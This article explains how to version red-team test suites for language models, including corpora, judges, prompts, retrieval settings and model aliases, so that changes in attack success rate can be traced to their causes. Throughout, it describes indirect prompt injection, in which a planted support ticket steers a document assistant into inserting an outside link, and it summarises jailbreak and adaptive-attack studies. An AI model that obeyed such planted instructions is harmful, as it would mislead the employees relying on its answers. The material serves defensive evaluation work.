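# Versioning red-team tests so that changed results can be explained

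## How a red-team test produces a score

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The term passed from military war games to computer security and then to AI, according to a 2025 post on AI testing by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. With a language model, red teaming usually means trying to get outputs or actions that the developer has ruled out. Human red-teamers often improvise, but a red-team test suite is repeatable. Engineers store a set of attacks (the corpus), run them against the system, and report the share that achieved their goal, called the attack success rate (ASR).

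Teams compare attack success rates (ASRs) to decide whether a new release is safer than the last one. But an ASR depends on a chain of components, most of which can change for reasons unrelated to safety. There is little settled practice for handling these changes. In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft guidance on automated testing and acknowledged in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

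### From an attack to a label

A company might use an assistant to answer employees' questions from its documents. When an employee types a question, software searches the documents for relevant passages, which is the retrieval step. The software then puts the question and the best passages into a prompt, and a language model writes an answer from the passages. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

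A case is one test of this assistant. It consists of an attack input, the channel that delivers it and the outcome that counts as failure. Suppose customers' support tickets go into the document store, and one ticket contains text telling the assistant to add a link to an outside website to its answers. The ticket text is the attack input, and the channel is a planted document. The test program then sends an ordinary question about refunds, and the assistant fails the case if its answer contains the link. The scenarios in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) have the same structure: a legitimate task, data with an attack hidden in it, and a malicious task that the system should not carry out.

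The other main channel is the user's own message. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, from indirect attacks, in which the user is the victim. Planted documents are the worse problem for a company assistant. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that an attacker can submit one through a legitimate route, such as a support ticket or a product review, and that it can then affect every user whose question retrieves it. Defenses that inspect only the user's message do not check these documents.

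A stored test case can become incorrect even if the assistant hasn't changed. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports an example from tests of web-browsing agents. One task had the agent read an account balance off a mock banking site. The test file listed $12,450 as the right answer, but the site had come to display $8,432.67, so the test program marked correct readings as failures. Saban left the task out of the headline result, which is 0 successful attacks in 140 attempts. With the task included, the result for the same models is 2 in 158.

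Retrieval comes next, and it determines whether the attack happens at all. In a typical setup, software splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers with an embedding model, and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. It then adds only the top few chunks to the prompt, in some systems after a second model, called a reranker, has reordered them.

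In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many documents were still retrieved after an attack was added to them. They inserted seven types of attack into product descriptions, re-indexed the collection and ran the whole pipeline. Of the attacked documents that had originally ranked tenth, about 80% stayed in the retriever's top ten; the attack text had changed the rest enough to push them out. For attacks that used fixed text ordering the model to drop its task, only 59% stayed in. Earlier studies of these attacks overstated the danger because they skipped retrieval and gave the document directly to the model.

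So an engineer who cuts the number of passages from ten to five may remove the planted ticket from the prompt. The case then counts as resisted and ASR falls, although the model is no harder to fool. Yin and colleagues made the same cut, and mean attack success fell by 4.6 percentage points, and by 17 points for one attack method. Adding a few hundred documents about refunds might have the same effect, even if no engineer changes anything.

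The software then assembles the prompt by joining the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages and the employee's question into one text. Joining them makes the attack possible. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt and only predict what text comes next. Microsoft therefore puts markers around outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but still possible. A developer who later tidies the template and deletes the markers because they look odd weakens this defense by accident. Rewording the system prompt to sound friendlier might also weaken it, and hardly anyone would log that as a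 security change.

What the model writes depends on its version and on generation settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of each word. Newer versions aren't always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran matched attacks on three Claude models and found that robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then mostly fell back in the point release, Fable 5.1. Even when the version and all settings are fixed, a model can give different answers to the same request.

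The judge then labels the output as a successful or failed attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes the system's response and the original request and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a simple text search or another language model. For the planted ticket, a search for the link is enough. Checking whether the assistant misstated the refund policy requires a judge model with written criteria, and people edit those criteria.

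An edit of that kind can swamp everything else. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models and at first counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. The revised version, from November 2026, counts only responses that the judge also labeled harmful. ASR on Gemma 3 went from 68.7% to 33.7%, and on Gemma 4 from 33.9% to 12.3%, with no change to either model. (Judges also make mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

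Finally, the suite divides the number of successful attacks by the number of cases. If 12 of 200 attacks on the assistant succeed, ASR is 6%. "Success" can mean success on a single attempt or on any of several, and both rates are called ASR. An attack with a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. When CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each against a Claude model from 2024, the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%.

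### Rules that must hold and rates that move

Some checks on the assistant don't belong in the ASR. Suppose the same document store holds a salary file that only payroll staff may see. The test signs in as a support agent, submits a question about salaries and checks the list of retrieved passages. Nothing from the salary file must ever appear there, whatever the question. Ordinary code enforces this before the model receives anything, so the result doesn't depend on how easily the model is fooled, and a single failure means there is a bug.

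Microsoft calls this a deterministic defense, one that guarantees a particular attack won't succeed. The model's own resistance to the planted ticket is a probabilistic defense, which only makes success less likely. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable inside the model, and that designers should rely on deterministic safeguards outside it.

Fixed rules and the model's resistance to attack need different pass marks. In *Red Teams, Fixtures, and Tests That Load Malicious Documents*, a chapter of practical advice, Nakrani recommends blocking a release if any fixed rule fails, but tracking the model's failures to resist as a rate and blocking only if that rate rises or exceeds an agreed limit. That seems right. Mixing the two is dangerous because one leaked salary file among 200 cases adds half a percentage point to ASR, the same as one unwanted link.

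A single case can contain both kinds of check. One measures how often the model writes the link. If the company also runs a filter that strips links to unapproved sites, a second check applies a fixed rule that the link must not reach the employee. The suite should record the two results separately. Nakrani adds that tests of access rules should run against a real document index. A test against a simulated index can pass while a configuration mistake leaves the real one open.

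### Reproducing a result and attributing it

Suppose the assistant's ASR rose from 6% in March to 9% in April, or from 12 cases to 18. In between, the provider updated the model, a developer reworded the system prompt, someone rebuilt the document index, and a colleague revised the judge criteria.

Reproducing the March result means running the same inputs again and getting the same output or, if the model samples its words at random, a rate within the usual range of variation. This requires a complete list of the settings and continued access to everything on it. Saban's list for a browsing agent includes the model version, the temperature, the attack text, the system prompt, the step limit and the size of the browser window. Saban also audited six red-teaming papers and found that four used a now-retired target model and optimized attack texts that the researchers never released, so nobody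 can fully reproduce their numbers.

Attributing the change means finding out which input changed the score, and this takes more than reproducing both results. The team could save the March and April systems, each as a single package, and reproduce both 6% and 9% on demand without knowing which of the four changes mattered. To find out, it has to mix parts of the two systems, such as April's model with March's prompt, index and criteria. Four changes make 16 possible combinations, and the team has run two of them. It usually won't need all the others, but it has to be able to run the ones it picks.

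So every part needs its own version, stored separately. A file called the run record lists the versions and settings that produced each result. The team also needs March's individual outputs so it can apply April's criteria to them without running the system again. It also needs to run an unchanged system repeatedly, because six extra failures could be partly luck.

This information is hard to collect afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that flawed comparisons of attack success rates are often infeasible to correct unless the original team logged its data in very fine detail. They ran new experiments for their own case study because reanalyzing the existing logs wasn't enough.

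### What a fixed corpus can show

A fixed corpus is good at catching regressions, which are cases that the system used to resist and now fails. Mitra ran the same 400 harmful requests once against each Gemma generation and got ASRs of 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. About two dozen more requests succeeded against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2, so at least that many flipped from resisted to successful. Mitra rightly claims no statistical significance with only one run per model, but the flipped requests are still useful because an engineer can read them.

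The level of the ASR is much harder to interpret, because it covers only attacks that someone has already written. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, while attacks that adapt to their target still succeed. A corpus of old public attacks will probably score near zero on a current frontier model, even if a determined attacker could get through.

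*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model with a range of defenses. Averaged across defenses, the most successful fixed attack had an ASR of 21.7% and the most successful adaptive attack had an ASR of 41.8%. The comparison is rough because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. Still, other evidence also suggests that adaptive attacks succeed more often. Red-teamers working with CAISI wrote new attacks for that same 2024 Claude model and raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In a later public contest, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each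 of 13 frontier models.

CSET describes red-team results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove there is none. The conditions can also be narrower than they seem. When Saban placed attacks in web pages, none of the 140 attempts against two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded. When Saban instead put hand-written attacks into instruction files for coding agents, the best method succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 attempts.

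Nakrani therefore recommends running the fixed corpus on every change to catch regressions and, at each release or each quarter, bringing in people or programs that adapt their attacks to the system. For the document assistant, that means someone has to keep writing new tickets.

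## What each run must record, and how versions are numbered

People are unlikely to remember a month later everything that differed between two runs, so the test program should write the run record itself each time it runs. Engineers who fill in a form by hand tend to write down the settings they meant to use, which may not be the ones the program used.

### What belongs in the record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a good starting list in its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to keep complete logs of the tested model's inputs and outputs, and separate logs for the judge. It also tells them to record the model version, the provider, the generation settings, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration and the code's commit hash, which is Git's identifier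 for a saved state of the code. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different prompt-length limits or different degrees of compression, which can change its behavior.

That guide covers testing models on their own. The record for a document assistant must also include the retrieval settings and an index snapshot, a frozen copy of the searchable documents.

Correct answers can also go out of date, like the bank balance in Saban's tests. If a test case counts misstating the refund policy as a failure, it should name the version of the policy it relies on.

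A record of the March run might look like this, with only the first characters of each hash:

```yaml
record_format: 1
run: 2026-03-16-a
purpose: release comparison
corpus:
  version: 3-A
  hash: 7c1e90...
  case_list: cases.csv        # ID and hash of all 200 cases
assistant:
  model: vendor-model-2026-02-11
  provider: vendor's own API
  system_prompt: 41d8aa...
  prompt_template: e07b35...
  temperature: 0.2
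  max_output_tokens: 800
  attempts_per_case: 1
retrieval:
  index_snapshot: docs-2026-03-15, b92f6c...
  embedding_model: embed-v2
  chunk_size: 400 tokens
  passages_returned: 10
  reranker: none
judge:
  link_search: 2-A
  model: judge-model-2025-11-04
  criteria: 5fa3c2...
  temperature: 0
code:
  commit: 08b1d7...
  uncommitted_edits: none
  dependency_list: c64e19...
results:
  succeeded: 12
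  resisted: 188
  missing: 0
files:
  outputs.jsonl: 93ad07...    # prompts, retrieved passages, answers
  judge_log.jsonl: 2be8f4...
```

The record states each run's purpose so that nobody compares a release with a half-finished debugging run, and the network's guide recommends tagging runs for this reason. It lists the reranker as "none" because a missing line could also mean that nobody recorded it. It notes uncommitted edits because a Git commit hash identifies only committed code. Without that line, an engineer who changes the link search and runs the suite before committing would get a record that points to a different version of the code from the one that ran.

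The two files at the end are large but worth keeping. The total of 12 successes doesn't identify which cases succeeded, so without the raw outputs the team can't list the cases that flipped between March and April.

These files also contain working attacks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends keeping anything that could help an attacker out of public reports and passing it securely to the system's developers or to government institutes. The public should still get metadata or a general description. Most of the record can circulate freely while the attack texts stay in a restricted store. A hash doesn't reveal a long, original attack text, but someone could identify a short or well-known one by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

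### Content hashes and resolved values

A content hash is a short string that a program computes from the bytes of a file. The most common hash function, SHA-256, returns 64 characters whether the file holds one word or the whole document index. The same bytes always give the same hash, and almost any edit gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so in practice two different files won't match by accident.

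File names don't offer this protection. A file called `system_prompt_final.txt` can hold one text in March and another in April.

A hash also changes when a file changes in ways a reader can't see, such as when an editor saves the judge criteria with different line-ending characters. Many programs therefore normalize a file before hashing it, for example by standardizing line endings and sorting the settings alphabetically. That's fine for a settings file, but attack inputs need to be hashed byte for byte. Some attacks depend on invisible characters or odd spacing, and normalizing them could give two different attacks the same hash.

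Giving every case a permanent ID and its own hash makes it possible to tell which cases changed, whereas a single hash for the whole corpus shows only that something did. If case 117 has a new hash in April, someone edited it, and if its ID is missing, someone removed it. The program can compute the corpus hash from the sorted list of IDs and case hashes, so that reordering the cases doesn't change it.

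Some platforms keep this history automatically. Langfuse, a platform for testing applications built on language models, creates a new timestamped version of a dataset whenever a user adds, edits or deletes an item (Mayerhofer, 2025, *Dataset Item Versioning*). Users can see what changed in each item, and each experiment stays linked to the version it ran on. Changes to the dataset's schema, the set of fields each item has, don't create a new version, so a team that added a field for the attack's channel would have to record that change separately.

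A version history shows which expected answers each experiment used, but the team still has to decide whether it can compare the results. In Mayerhofer's ten-item example, an expert corrects an error in the expected output for item 9 between two experiments, and the announcement concludes that both experiments "remain comparable". That conclusion goes too far, because the correction alone could move the score by ten percentage points.

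Settings that nobody wrote down are harder to catch. Suppose the team never specified how many passages to retrieve, because its search library returns ten by default. In April an upgrade lowers the default to five. The team's command and configuration file are identical in both months, and so are their hashes, but in some cases the planted ticket no longer reaches the prompt. The record therefore needs the resolved value, which is the number the program used after filling in its defaults. Someone could use the library's version number to look up the old default later, but they would have to suspect the default first.

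### A worked example: JudgeArena's metadata file

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that ranks chat models by having a judge model compare their answers to the same questions. The program writes a metadata file for every run, and the paper documents each field and prints an abridged example. The program isn't a red-team tool, and it reports wins and losses instead of an attack success rate (ASR).

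| Field | Contents | Published example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema version | Layout of the file, so that later software can still read it | Version 1 |
| Timestamps | Start, end and duration | 27 February 2026, 325.7 seconds |
| Entry point | Function that started the run | `generate_and_evaluate.main` |
| Command | Exact command line | 30 questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark |
| Run configuration | Key settings, including resolved defaults | Two models, one judge, fixed answer order |
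| Results | Totals | 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties, 2 missing |
| Inputs | Number of questions and of answers from each model | 30 of each |
| Environment | Python version and operating system | Python 3.12.12 on Linux |
| Dependencies | Versions of the libraries that the program uses directly | Includes vLLM 0.10.2, which runs the models |
| Git | Branch and commit hash | A development branch |
| Judge prompt hashes | One for the system prompt, one for the user template | Two SHA-256 hashes |
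| Question-set hash | One hash for the set of question numbers, in any order | One SHA-256 hash |
| Artifacts | Path and size of every other output file | `annotations.csv`, 155,010 bytes |

A record needs counts as well as a rate, because the rate depends on whether missing results are included in the total. The win rate of 0.143 in the example's results field is (3 + 1) / 28, counting each tie as half a win, so the program left out the two missing comparisons. Including them would have given 0.133. The same choice arises in red-team suites when an attack makes the provider's filter return an error instead of an answer. If 12 of 200 attacks succeed and 20 return errors, ASR is 6% with the errors included in the total and 6.7% without them.

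Each run records separate hashes for the judge's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, and its user template, which sets out the answers and the format for scoring them. If only the template's hash differs between two runs, an engineer knows to check the template. Some settings also change the template, and therefore its hash. For example, asking the judge to explain its scores swaps in a different template.

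The run configuration alone wouldn't be enough. In the paper's case study, the resolved value for the judge prompt is only a name, "default". If the developers later change the default prompt, the value will still be "default", but the prompt's hash will differ. The text can't be recovered from a hash, so the team must also keep the prompt itself or the code that contains it.

The question-set hash covers the questions' numbers but not their text. It can confirm that two runs used questions 1 to 30, but it would stay the same if someone rewrote question 17 between runs. This would be a serious gap for a red-team corpus, where small changes in wording can decide whether an attack works. Hashing the text of each case closes the gap.

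File sizes have a similar weakness, because they can reveal an incomplete file but stay the same when a label changes from 0 to 1. That edit could make a resisted attack count as a successful one, so the March specimen includes hashes of its output files. It also includes a hash of the full dependency list, including libraries that other libraries install, because JudgeArena's dependencies field covers only direct dependencies.

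JudgeArena can also log how often a run hit a length limit. In the case study, 24.1% of the answers from the small model EuroLLM-1.7B stopped exactly at the output limit, compared with 0.1% for Olmo-3-7B. The program also shortened about 5% of EuroLLM-1.7B's prompts to fit. If the document assistant reaches its limit of 800 tokens (word fragments) just before it would have written the planted link, the suite counts the attack as resisted. Lowering the limit could therefore reduce ASR without making the assistant safer.

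The metadata isn't always enough to reproduce a run exactly, though Lushtaku and colleagues write in an appendix to the paper that it can "fully reconstruct any evaluation". They are more accurate in the limitations section, where they acknowledge that nobody can pin a closed model that runs on another company's servers, because its behavior can change over time. Calculations on graphics processors can also vary slightly between identical runs. Even an open model can be hard to pin if researchers reach it through a hosted service, as they did in the case study, where the judge was Google's open Gemma 4 31B, accessed through OpenRouter. A record can list a hosted model's name, provider and date, but the model offered under that name may later change.

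Lushtaku and colleagues also warn that numbers from different versions of JudgeArena will most likely not be comparable, and advise re-running every method for each comparison. That advice is safe, but following it is a lot of work for a team that changes its suite every week. Such a team needs to know which updates make results incomparable with earlier ones.

### Separate numbers for scores and for interfaces

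Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 test tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software. Under its *Task Versioning* scheme, each task has a version in the form N-X, such as 3-A. Developers raise N, the comparability version, whenever a change could make old and new scores incomparable for the same model, for example when they edit the dataset, the scoring logic or the prompts, or fix a bug that affects results.

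X moves to the next letter when the task's interface (how people call it) changes. Renaming a setting from `max_toks` to `max_tokens` breaks existing commands but doesn't change the scores, so 3-D becomes 3-E. Adding an optional setting also changes the letter, because older versions can't run a command that uses it.

N and X increase independently, and neither returns to an earlier value. If the scoring of a task at 1-C changes, the task becomes 2-C, not 2-A. If its interface changes at the same time, it becomes 2-D. Every increase needs an entry in a changelog, a dated list of changes.

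For the document assistant, rewording the planted ticket or editing the judge criteria would raise N. Renaming the setting that selects a corpus file would raise X. Upgrading the assistant's model would raise neither, because the test measures the model, but the record still has to name the new model.

Under a strict reading, adding a case is a dataset change, so it raises N too. A team that writes new tickets every week would then be unable to compare results from one week to the next. The team can avoid this by keeping a fixed core of cases with its own version number.

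### What a longer timeout did to MLE-bench

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on past machine-learning competitions. On 26 February 2026 the task moved from 3-A to 4-B. The changelog lists a longer time limit of six minutes per item, new processor and memory options, and a change to how the data downloads. The number changed because an agent with more time may submit better work, and the letter changed because of the new options.

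The guide imagines a user who tests GPT-4o on version 3, upgrades the software and then tests GPT-5 on version 4. Its scores are illustrative, not real measurements:

| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The user sees only 90.9% and 95.5%, and would probably credit GPT-5 with a gain of 4.6 points. On version 4 alone the gap is 3.5 points, and on version 3 alone it is 3.1. The rest comes from the timeout. (None of these gaps would mean much anyway. The standard errors run from 4.4 to 7 points, and the guide advises treating differences within about two standard errors as noise.)

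The other two cells show the remedies. The user can backfill by running GPT-4o again on version 4, or freeze by installing the old software and running GPT-5 on version 3. Inspect Evals notes that both involve re-running evaluations, which can be expensive.

Backfilling requires one run for every old system the team still wants to compare. If a chart shows six past releases of the document assistant, one increase in N means six re-runs of 200 cases, or 1,200 conversations plus judging. It also requires working copies of the old systems, including their models, prompts and index snapshots. Backfilling a system becomes impossible once its model is no longer available, and Lushtaku and colleagues note that GPT-4o, which several benchmarks used as their judge, is being retired.

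Freezing requires one extra run for each new release, for as long as the team keeps the old version alive. Someone has to maintain aging libraries, and the old version's bugs stay in the results. The frozen test can also stop working for reasons outside the team's control. The previous MLE-bench entry, from a week earlier, records that the developers dropped a competition because it had become unavailable.

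Backfilling makes more sense for the jump from March to April, because it involves only one month-old system and gives a result on the version the team plans to keep using. Freezing suits a long trend line, at least until the frozen attacks stop working on newer models.

If only the judge or its criteria changed, the team needs neither remedy because it can re-score the stored March outputs under the new criteria.

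### Semantic versioning and the official guidance

The international network recommends semantic versioning, a more familiar scheme with three numbers, as in v1.0.0. In its guide, the first (major) number goes up for significant changes to the evaluation's design, the second (minor) for additions or adjustments, and the third (patch) for bug fixes. A version number is enough to trace a result to the version that produced it, but it's less useful for deciding whether two results are comparable, because even a small change can move the score. Adding 20 cases is a minor change and correcting the link search is a patch, but either could move ASR more than a redesign would.

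Inspect Evals shows the difference clearly because it uses both schemes. Each task has an N-X version, while the software package as a whole follows semantic versioning, under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*. The same change can look quite different in each:

| Change | Package version | Task version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rename a setting that users' commands rely on | Major | X rises |
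| Add a new optional setting | Minor | X rises |
| Fix a bug in the scoring | Patch | N rises if results can change |
| Fix how the dataset loads | Patch | N rises if results can change |

Package version numbers are almost the reverse of what someone comparing scores needs. The rename changes no score but gets the largest version change, while the scoring fix gets the smallest. This follows from the purpose of semantic versioning, which is to warn programmers that an update will break their code. But a team that looks only at the package number could install a "patch" and get a different ASR from the same system. One sample changelog entry in the policy describes a fix to how StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, selects its judge model. The entry gives the new task version, 2-B, next to the test's name, so readers can see that the task version changed.

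Semantic versioning would call a bug fix a patch, but a bug fix can change a test's results considerably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the researchers used a subset without the known errors, almost every agent scored better on predictability, a measure of how well an agent can tell which tasks it will get right.

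The network's guide also says that red-team tests "remain out of scope", even those that can be automated. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. A team that writes its own attacks and wants to explain a changed ASR is doing all three. The guide's advice on logs and settings applies well to red-team tests, but it doesn't cover attack channels, planted documents or retiring cases.

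The US guidance is still a draft. CAISI closed comments on its January draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 31 March 2026, and NIST's list of AI news showed no final version in early December. A team can borrow from AI 800-2, but shouldn't describe its record as meeting a finished NIST standard.

According to the Princeton comment, the draft recommends documenting the test's settings, tracking results, and considering whether to publish results for each item as well as totals. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers wanted more emphasis on repeated runs, and ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. One agent can fail the same few tasks every time while another with the same average fails different tasks on each run. Only the first agent's failures give engineers a fixed list of problems to work on. A run record has to keep the result of every attempt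 at every case to show this difference.

### Deciding whether a change matters

A program can compare hashes, but a person has to judge whether to raise N, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on results. Lushtaku and colleagues translated their judge's prompt from English into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese, and judged the same answers again. Each translation has a different hash, yet none of the 32 reported win rates, across eight models and four languages, moved by more than two percentage points. Mitra's revised counting rule, by contrast, roughly halved ASR on Gemma 3. In both cases, comparing hashes would show only that the judge's setup had changed.

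People sometimes raise N unnecessarily and sometimes fail to raise it when they should. A developer who shortens the judge criteria to make them clearer may drop the sentence about partial leaks and see no reason to raise N. The person who made the edit usually decides, often in a hurry, and raising N means colleagues have to backfill. If an edit changes the hash of a case, judge prompt or criteria file, a team's build system could refuse it until the author either raises N or writes down why the edit can't affect scores, and a second person agrees.

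Raising N too readily is also a problem. If it rises every week, every comparison comes with a warning, and people learn to ignore it. Inspect Evals has a mild form of this problem because related tasks share a changelog and change version together. In the FORTRESS safety evaluation, for example, one task consists of attacks and another of harmless requests. A fix to the attacks also raises the version of the harmless task, even though its scores haven't changed.

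If the provider updates a hosted judge model under the same name, the scores may change even though nobody edited anything. No hash changes, so nobody decides whether to change N, and it stays the same.

Where possible, it's better to measure the effect of a change than to guess. After an edit to the judge criteria, the team can re-score March's 200 outputs and count the labels that change. If none do, the March figure holds under both sets of criteria, but labels on future outputs could still differ. With no changes in 200, the true rate of change could be as high as about 1.5% (1 − 0.05^(1/200), at 95% confidence), or about three in 200.

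The check is much weaker for edits that affect only successful attacks. March had 12 successful attacks, and even if none of their labels changes, the true rate of label changes for such attacks could still be as high as 22%. Before deciding to leave N unchanged, the team should add successful attacks from earlier runs to the outputs it re-scores.

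## Prompts, model versions and generation settings

A team can measure the effect of an edit to the judge criteria by re-scoring the assistant's existing outputs. If someone edits the prompt or switches the model, the team needs new outputs, which also depend on servers and filters that only the provider controls.

### What the model receives

The document assistant's system prompt is the same for every question. The rest of the model's input comes from the prompt template, which has one slot for the retrieved passages and another for the employee's message. A planted ticket reaches the model through the passages slot, and a direct attack through the message slot. The software fills both slots, adds the system prompt and sends the result, called the final text, to the model.

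The March record contains a hash for the system prompt and another for the template, and `outputs.jsonl` holds the final prompt text for each of the 200 cases. The final text is kept because rebuilding it later from the parts might give a different result. The template may insert the current date, the software may cut passages that don't fit, and a bug in the code that joins the parts changes neither hash.

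*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran safety benchmarks on six models, both directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that make several model calls to produce one answer. One scaffold split each question into pieces for separate calls, and the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options. Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to that step, but in at most five inputs at any later position. Safety scores with this scaffold were 7.3 percentage points lower overall, probably in large part because of the missing options. The stored questions still had their options, so an engineer could find the problem only by reading the text of the individual calls.

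Templates can also fail on some models and work on others. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge and found one whose template contained a literal placeholder where the answer should go. Four of ten models misread it, and two of those returned mostly empty outputs. All four gave valid answers without the placeholder. In a red-team suite, this kind of fault would make the assistant look safer, because an empty answer contains no link and the suite would count the attack as resisted.

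The team still needs the separate hashes as well, to see which part changed when the final text of every case differs.

The provider of a hosted model inserts markers that separate the system prompt from the user's message, in a format called the chat template. The team can store the exact request it sent, but it can't see or store the text that results. A team that runs an open model itself can store both, and should, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists misconfigured chat templates among the faults that can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from average scores.

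### How far wording moves a score

Small changes in wording tend to move individual cases more than they move the average. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe answers across the models stayed between 8% and 13% for all five forms. No form was the most dangerous for every model. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 7.6% to 13.5%, while the indirect question cut DeepSeek-V3's from 18.9% to 6.8%.

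The results for single requests were much less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate was at most 14.9% for any one wording, yet 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five wordings. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests were safe in the original wording and unsafe in another. Random variation doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five more times at temperature 0, none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe.

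So a colleague who tidies the attack texts in the corpus could leave ASR at 6% while changing which 12 attacks succeed. An engineer who compared the two lists of failures would see regressions, although the assistant hadn't changed. That is a good reason to raise the comparability version even for edits that keep the meaning. The exact rates may not apply to the document assistant, because Zhou and colleagues used plain harmful requests instead of planted documents, and three of their four rewordings used the same Chinese translation software.

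Paraphrasing an attack can raise or lower its success rate, and the direction is hard to predict. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared attack templates with paraphrases of them on two public sets of harmful requests. The paraphrases raised attack success on WildGuard, but on HarmBench they lowered the overall attack success rate for six of seven models. One likely reason is that WildGuard's attacks consist of long, elaborate framing, which a paraphrase alters.

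Changing the format can have a larger effect. Gringras found that turning multiple-choice safety questions into open-ended ones moved scores by about 5 to 20 points. One model scored 90% on a bias benchmark with the answer options and 99% without them. However, a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. (Judge prompts are sensitive too. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the judge's prompt moved DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate between 13.3% and 37.5%.)

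*EvalSafetyGap*, a June 2026 survey, called format sensitivity in safety tests "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". That is too cautious about prompt wording, given the results from Zhou and colleagues. But the survey rightly recommends publishing the exact template, the generation settings and the number of prompt variants.

None of these experiments reworded a document assistant's system prompt, though that is probably the most common edit in practice. Gringras cites research in which system prompts affected the behavior of AI agents as much as the choice of model did, so even an edit for tone is reason to rerun the tests.

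### Model names and what they point to

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different model at any time. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Google promises in its documentation to give two weeks' notice of such switches by email, but the recipient may not be the person comparing attack success rates.

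A more specific model name is safer, but the provider can still redirect it to a different model. Google gives `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name, suitable for most finished applications. On 8 October it deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had come out only eight weeks earlier, now go to 3.8 Flash. A suite that requested `gemini-3.5-flash` in September and again in November would test two different models under identical settings, probably without an error message.

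A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to a single fixed snapshot even though the name has no date, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The run record should therefore contain both the name the program requested and the version the provider returned, if it returns one.

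An unnoticed switch can move ASR in either direction, as the loss of robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows.

A model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration of each model ID constant, but it can update the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior.

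The safety classifiers probably matter most for a red-team suite. They check requests or answers separately from the main model, and a provider may use them to block an attack before the model responds. If the provider makes them stricter, ASR falls even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

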